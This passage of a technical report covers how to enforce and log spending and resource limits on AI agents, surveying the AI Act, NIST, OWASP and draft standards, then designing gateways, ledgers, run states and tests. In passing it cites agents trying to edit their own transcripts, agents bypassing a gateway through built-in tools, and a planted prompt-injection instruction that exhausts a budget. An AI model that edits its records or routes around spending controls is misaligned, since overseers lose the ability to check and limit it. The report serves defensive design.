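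Agencies start from a baseline, which is a standard selection of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and then adapt it. SC-24 is only in the high baseline, and SI-17 and SC-6 are in none. AU-3, which covers the content of audit records, is in all three. An agency running a low-impact agent may therefore have to record a stop without having to plan what state the agent stops in.

### NIST's work on agents

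In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. The proposal has separate use cases for single agents and for several agents working together. The overlays for agents would be a natural place to specify that a budget stop counts as a failure under SC-24 and to define the state the system should then enter, but the concept paper is not binding.

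Other NIST drafts are less relevant. According to Zhao, the first public draft of AI 300-1 covers documenting datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. An agent's budget belongs to the orchestrator, so a complete description of the model could omit it. A second draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation. Zhao treats both as work in progress as of September 2026.

### OWASP's verification standard

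OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a catalogue of testable security requirements. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters. Chapter 9 covers agents and orchestration, and its section C9.1 covers execution budgets, loop control and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker is software that stops a run when a measure, such as the number of repeated failures, passes a threshold.

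OWASP writes the AISVS requirements so that a tester can check them. One example, from another section of the chapter, is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An operator could write a budget test in the same form, such as "Verify that the orchestrator refuses any ordinary call that could take the run past $9.50." A tester can request such a call and see whether the orchestrator refuses it, but can't test a promise to "control AI costs responsibly."

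Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar settings. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production, which would suit an agent that pays refunds.

A buyer can make AISVS binding by including it in a contract. The contract should state the version, because requirement numbers may change. OWASP locks each published version, so "v1.0" followed by a requirement number will keep its meaning, while "C9.1" alone refers to the latest version. The buyer also has to settle who may raise a budget and who pays for an overrun, because AISVS is not a governance framework.

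OWASP's separate guidance on limiting use warns that rate limits may be unsuitable where they would block safety-critical functions, such as emergency dispatch or medical triage. The operator of such a system may need a reserve or a human fallback before setting a hard limit. OWASP also advises that the means of stopping a compromised agent should work without the agent's cooperation, which favours a gateway over an instruction in the prompt.

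### Two lists of risks

OWASP's lists of leading risks are meant to raise awareness, while AISVS supplies detailed controls. SC Media reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place in the 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in 2026. The rise suggests growing concern but does not measure how often agents exceed their budgets. The category also includes attacks that send huge numbers of queries to copy a model, which have little to do with an agent in a loop.

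Forcepoint, whose simulation SC Media covered, recommends a hard spending cap for each access key. Its researcher Jyotika Singh considers ownership the harder problem, because security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. A company can therefore have a cap, an alert and a compliance document but nobody who responds.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list for agents. Its eighth entry is cascading failures, in which a fault in one agent spreads to others. A badly handled resource limit could start such a failure. For example, a parent agent might treat a sub-agent's partial result as complete, and a payment agent might then act on it. The parent might also keep restarting the sub-agent, using up more of the shared budget each time.

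These lists have no legal force. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer guide to threats, carries a notice that it is general information and not legal advice. A court or customer might still use such documents to judge what a careful operator should have known, depending on the contract and local law.

### Internet drafts on permission and budgets

Two drafts would tie limits more closely to an agent's permission to act. Zhao describes AIMS, a draft on agent authorization that an IETF working group has taken up. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. The required fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a record for refund 131 could meet the minimum without the customer's name or the amount. OWASP's agentic list recommends logging such details.

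*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed plan that contains a finite set of permitted actions. Each attempt at an action uses a fixed amount of a shared budget. The software checks the budget and the right to perform the action in a single transaction, which prevents two agents from using the same allowance at once. Because the plan sets these amounts in advance, the budget limits attempts but does not measure the resources each attempt actually uses.

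Schrock's draft, dated 3 August 2026, expires on 4 February 2027 and is intended only for experimental status. Words such as "must" in an internet draft apply to software whose developers say it follows the draft. They create no legal duty, as Zhao points out.

### Requirements and gaps

| Source | Requirement | Force | Gap for limit breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Ability to log relevant events automatically | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No field for the limit, the amount used or the stop reason |
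| AI Act, Article 14 | People can halt the system in a safe state | Same | No automatic limit; no definition of a safe state |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to faults and attacks | Same | Fail-safe plans are optional; no cap on resources |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keep logs for at least six months | Same | Nothing to keep if the system did not log the breach |
| NIST SC-24 and SI-17 | Planned state and procedures after a failure | Binding on US agencies that select them | The organisation has to list budget stops itself |
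| NIST SC-6 | Allocate resources by priority, quota or another method | Same | No rule for work in flight when a quota runs out |
| NIST AU-3 and AU-5 | Content of audit records; response to logging failures | In every federal baseline | No limit value or measured use; overwriting allowed |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Voluntary | No legal presumption under the AI Act without a listing in the Official Journal |
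| OWASP AISVS, C9.1 | Execution budgets, loop control and circuit breakers | Voluntary, unless a contract includes it | The operator chooses the amounts and who may raise them |
| OWASP's two lists | Awareness of unbounded consumption and cascading failures | Voluntary | A ranking of risks, not a test of a system |
| AIMS | Tamper-evident records of agents' actions | Draft | Minimum fields omit details such as the recipient |
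| Schrock's draft | Signed plan with budgets for attempts | Experimental draft | Fixed charges do not measure actual cost |

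## How do these requirements shape an orchestration framework?

Laws and standards leave the design of the orchestrator to the operator, but the problems described so far narrow the choice. Every call must pass through the software that decides whether calls may go ahead. The agent must not be able to change that software, and someone must be able to check that it works. Computer security researchers set out the same conditions more than fifty years ago.

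### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a problem the US Air Force had with shared computers, where one user's program could read or change another's files. The proposed remedy was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with what the user is allowed to do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

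- **Tamper-proof.** If anyone can alter the mechanism, nobody can vouch for its decisions.
- **Always invoked.** It has to check every program, including the operating system itself.
- **Small enough to analyse and test.** Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, which made them practically impossible to validate.

A budget check can follow the same design, treating the agent as the untrusted user. This makes sense even if the agent isn't hostile, because text it reads can change what it requests.

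Budgets differ from permissions because every approved call reduces what is left for the next one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows in a formal model that an attacker's planted instruction can make the agent send an email that uses the last unit of the budget, so the monitor then refuses the agent's legitimate reply. A budget limits how many calls happen but not which ones, so the monitor also has to check permissions.

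### From requirements to parts

The framework should store the limit and the counter where the agent has no credentials to change them. Kodathala keeps the policy on a separate host for this reason. Brömme's account of agents trying to edit their own transcripts suggests that operators shouldn't rely on an agent to leave its limits alone.

An orchestration framework should send all calls through one gateway, because a gateway is useful only if no other route exists. In *Your Agent Needs an Allowance*, shyanming, a vendor of managed AI operations, describes almost putting a spending check in a function that guarded seven routes, when about forty ran through a lower-level function. The design documents had named the wrong function, and the engineers found the right one by tracing the actual calls.

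Kodathala found a similar gap in tests with two agent runtimes. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled, the model used those tools and never used the gateway. An operator should therefore disable overlapping tools and keep the provider's access keys at the gateway, so that calls that bypass it fail.

The framework needs a ledger whose reservations survive a crash. Otherwise, a restarted orchestrator will treat committed money as available. The ledger also has to check the remaining budget and reserve from it in one step.

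**Explicit run states.** The gateway needs to know whether a run may still make calls, and four states are enough:

| State | Calls the gateway accepts | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Ordinary calls that fit the budget | The task ends, a limit trips or someone cancels |
| Stopping | Calls on the clean-up list | Clean-up ends or its deadline passes |
| Suspended | None | Someone approves more work or closes the run |
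| Closed | None | Nothing, though late outcomes and costs still enter the ledger |

The gateway has to check the state in the same step as the reservation, or the run could begin stopping between the two.

**Cancelling an agent should also stop every sub-agent below it.** If the ledger stores each agent's parent, the gateway can check the whole chain before each call and refuse the call if any agent above the caller has stopped. When it resumes work, shyanming's system restarts only the items on a saved list of what it paused, so a schedule that the customer had already switched off stays off.

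The **record writer** runs outside the agent's process, so it keeps running if the agent's program crashes. The gateway sends each call only after the writer has confirmed the intent.

### How small can the monitor be?

Anderson's third condition is a reason to keep most of an orchestrator out of the monitor. Condensing text, choosing a model and writing summaries can happen elsewhere. The monitor needs to contain only the limits, the ledger, the run states and the code that saves an intent before dispatch.

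Published examples are fairly small. The core of Khan's budget tool is about 225 of its 1,180 lines. Jing's system for checking agents' actions has 1,635 lines and a policy file of 17 rules.

*Agenra* (2026) proves properties of its core in advance, using Lean, a language for writing programs and checking proofs about them. Ordinary Python code passes each call to this core, which deducts the quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs. The proofs don't cover the Python code, the tools, or whether the person who gave the approval judged correctly. Likewise, a ledger proved to subtract correctly would still deduct too little if a call's resource use were underestimated.

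### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* combines most of these parts in one working system. It treats each agent as a process, much as an operating system treats a program, and records which process started which. A call goes ahead only if the process is live and has permission, the task allows the action, any required approval exists, the budget has room, and the system supports the operation.

Each call a sub-agent makes also counts against the budget of every agent above it, so a sub-agent may have to stop before it has used its own budget. Suppose an agent may make 100 tool calls and starts a sub-agent with a limit of 30, which starts another with a limit of 20. The first sub-agent has made 18 calls and the second 12. Together they have used all 30 calls allowed to the first, so the system refuses the second sub-agent's next call, although it has 8 left of its own. A sub-agent can count on its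 full budget only if somebody has reserved those calls for it.

A call to an outside service goes through five steps:

1. The system works out exactly what the call would do and rejects it if it cannot fit the budget. This preflight check holds nothing back and only saves the effort of preparing a call that has no chance.
2. In a single database transaction, it checks permission again, reserves the budget and saves the intent.
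3. Just before dispatch, it checks that nothing relevant has changed, and then sends the call.
4. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
5. It settles the reservation.

Step 4 can be final before step 5 happens, because the outside service is not part of the database transaction. If a payment service has paid a refund and the orchestrator then fails to save the cost, cancelling the database entry will not bring the money back. The system therefore records the payment before the cost and leaves the reservation open. If it waited for the cost, a crash in between could leave a confirmed payment marked as uncertain. The open reservation overstates how much of the budget has been used, which is safer than understating it.

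Before it accepts new work after a crash, the restarted system first deals with unfinished calls to outside services, then settles or releases old reservations. The order matters because a service's receipt may show whether a call ever started.

The system's counters do not measure the amount billed. One logical model call can include several attempts to reach the provider. In twelve test runs, the system counted 189 logical calls but 195 attempts. A cap on logical calls therefore limits work only approximately.

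### How well did it work?

The main test had 33 scripted tasks, some of which included attempts at forbidden actions. *Agent libOS* completed all 33 safely, and none of the 119 effects it produced was unauthorised. Three simpler designs, including a wrapper that asks for confirmation, were safe on 13 tasks each. Those designs deliberately lacked the protections under test, so their poor results were predictable.

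With one protection removed at a time, 31 tasks remained safe without separate memory areas for each process, and 32 remained safe without the rule that narrows permissions when an agent copies itself. Every version kept the budget check, so the experiment does not measure how much that check contributes.

The crash tests are more relevant to resource limits. Six cases interrupted work at different points around a call to an outside service, and the system passed all of them. In each case, the service had to have received the call at most once after a restart, and a second restart had to leave the same evidence as the first. In another test, the system found and resolved 1,000 pending effects in a history of 100,000.

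A real model also completed twelve runs of four workflows without a safety failure. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a system that fails one run in five would still pass all twelve about 7% of the time if the runs were independent. The paper does not measure delay or running cost.

*Agent libOS* does not meet Anderson's conditions. It checks calls that go through it but cannot stop other code on the same machine from bypassing it. It runs in an ordinary Python process, and an administrator with access to the database can change its records. An operator also has to trust the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system and the people who approve requests, which is far too much to verify in the way Anderson wanted. A smaller core could use the same five steps.

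### Where should enforcement happen?

| Location | What it can see | What bypasses it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The task, steps, sub-agents and tool arguments | Code that calls a provider directly | A restart may reset the counter |
| Gateway | Every routed call and who made it | Built-in tools, other keys and other network routes | All agents stop, or they continue without a limit |
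| Provider | Its own usage across all the customer's programs | Other providers and separately billed tools | A late or missing cut-off, which the operator cannot repair |
| Operating system | Local processes, memory, files and network traffic | Work on other machines | A local program can exhaust the machine |

A gateway is harder to bypass than a check in the agent's program, but it also becomes a target, because in Kodathala's design, anyone who takes over the gateway host controls every decision.

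Provider caps have the gaps described earlier, but they work even if the operator's software is badly written. Khan describes a cap on Amazon's cloud that can withdraw access when a session reaches its threshold.

The operating system can limit what a tool does after it starts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) uses Linux control groups, which apply limits across a tree of processes. It notes that a compiler may need gigabytes of memory while reading a file needs very little, so a single fixed cap suits neither. Per-call limits can be hard to set up. When *TideSand* (2026) adapted AgentCgroup's controller to its own containers, it could not create a separate group for each tool call, so each limit applied to the whole sandbox.

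Lower-level monitors also have to infer what an action means. *Tether* (2026) infers actions such as copying or uploading from a program's requests to the operating system. These requests do not usually show exactly which data went where, so *Tether* may assume more effects than actually occurred. This caution can block harmless work.

*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the host's input and output, where it can catch actions that the agent never declared as tool calls. The monitor can hold back some effects, such as an outgoing email, before they leave the machine. If it refuses one, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had succeeded.

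In most multi-agent systems, the gateway seems the best place for the main limit. A slightly higher provider cap guards against gateway errors, and operating-system limits guard against runaway local programs.

### When the budget service is down

A gateway that cannot reach its ledger cannot check how much money is left. If it refuses every call, one database fault stops every agent, but if it accepts them all, a faulty agent can spend without limit until the database returns.

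shyanming's system splits the problem. Its usage counters are in a fast cache, and if that fails, customers' agents keep working. The flag that marks an account as paused is in a durable database, so an account that has already reached its cap stays paused. This protects customers from a brief cache fault, but an agent that starts looping during the fault will not trigger a new pause. Suppose fifty agents each spend $10 an hour. A two-hour fault could then add $1,000 before anyone counts it.

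A lease avoids most of this. While the service works, each run receives a small part of its budget in advance, and the ledger records the whole amount as reserved. If the connection breaks, the run can spend only its lease. Khan recommends a distributed service of this kind for large systems.

If a run has a lease of 20 cents, keeps 6 cents for clean-up and reserves 2 cents for each call, it can always make at least seven more ordinary calls. A hundred such runs make $20 unavailable for other uses. The lease also needs a time limit, because somebody may cancel the run while the ledger is down, and the gateway would not receive the cancellation. For the same reason, payments and emails should wait until the ledger is back, unless they are part of an approved clean-up.

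While the budget service is unavailable, each run has to log its costs durably so that it can report them afterwards. If that log is lost, the ledger should charge the full amount leased to the run. A run that stops because of the outage should give the reason as "budget service unavailable", to distinguish it from a spent budget, which waiting won't fix. If staff restore the ledger from a backup, they have to add all spending since that backup before any agent resumes, or the ledger will show money that has already been spent as available.

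### What the design costs

The check itself takes little time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. But connecting to a separate host, making a durable write or getting an exact token count from the provider can take much longer.

Idle reservations matter most to customers who pay in advance. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve $3,000 a day under the tool's default estimates, though never all at once. If each session lasted ten minutes and they were spread evenly over the day, about seven would be active at a time, reserving $3 each, or at most about $21 in total.

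Controls also stop good work. Jing's system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, and Kodathala's gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. Both examples concern permissions, but cautious cost estimates have the same effect. A fixed task plan like that of Chen and colleagues also leaves an agent with no budget for a necessary extra step it discovers.

### When a simple counter is enough

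A small system may need none of this machinery, only a four-line counter like the one that kept a single agent within its cap in Khan's tests. It could look like this:

```
estimate = most_this_call_can_cost(request)
if spent + estimate > cap: stop("next_call_over_limit")
reply = send(request)
spent = spent + reply.cost
```

If the call fails without reporting a cost, the program should add the estimate instead. Otherwise repeated timeouts would look free.

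A counter that stops the agent at a spending cap is a sensible choice for a single agent that makes one call at a time, changes nothing outside its own files and restarts only when its owner restarts it. A prepaid balance with automatic top-ups switched off provides a second limit if the counter has a bug. The owner can record the cap, the amount spent and the reason for the stop in a plain log line.

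The counter is enough for a single agent that isn't restarted automatically and doesn't send payments or emails. An operator can add other safeguards as they are needed: a lock when a second agent shares the budget, a stored balance when software restarts the agent automatically, and a saved record of each intended payment or email when the agent begins sending them.

### A test plan

Operators should test every limit by triggering it deliberately before an agent reaches it in real use. A short script can replace the model and request the next call, which makes the tests repeatable and uses no tokens. Simulated outside services should keep their own logs, as the service in the *Agent libOS* crash tests did, so testers can compare what happened with what the orchestrator recorded.

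| Test | State to check | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Request a call that exactly reaches each limit, then one just above it | The first call runs; the second does not | Limit, amount used and size of the refused call |
| Let two sub-agents request the last 8 cents together | One call goes out | One reservation and one refusal |
| Kill the orchestrator after a refund is sent but before its cost is settled | The customer receives one refund | Intent, unknown outcome, lookup and one settlement |
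| Cancel a parent with a sub-agent running and a job queued | Neither starts new work | The parent's stop and every call still open |
| Fill the log | The run stops within its reserved log space | Complete trigger and stop entries |
| Disconnect the budget service | Spending ends with the lease | A stop reason that names the service |
| Try to raise a limit with the agent's own credentials | The limit stays the same | The attempt and the refusal |

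The crash test needs five versions, which interrupt the system before the intent is saved, after it is saved, after dispatch, after the outcome and after settlement. Testers should restart the system twice in each version, because a repair that works once may add a second charge when it runs again. They should also confirm that the planned fault occurred.

Someone who did not run the test should check the records by trying to work out from the log alone which limit stopped the run, what remains unfinished and who can extend the budget. If they have to ask the programmer, the log is missing a field.

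The test plan also needs ordinary tasks that should finish without interruption. Jing's tests uncovered four faults that no design review had found. One of them didn't show up in the overall figures because it made the system stricter, and a test suite with only attacks and breakdowns would count such a fault as a success.
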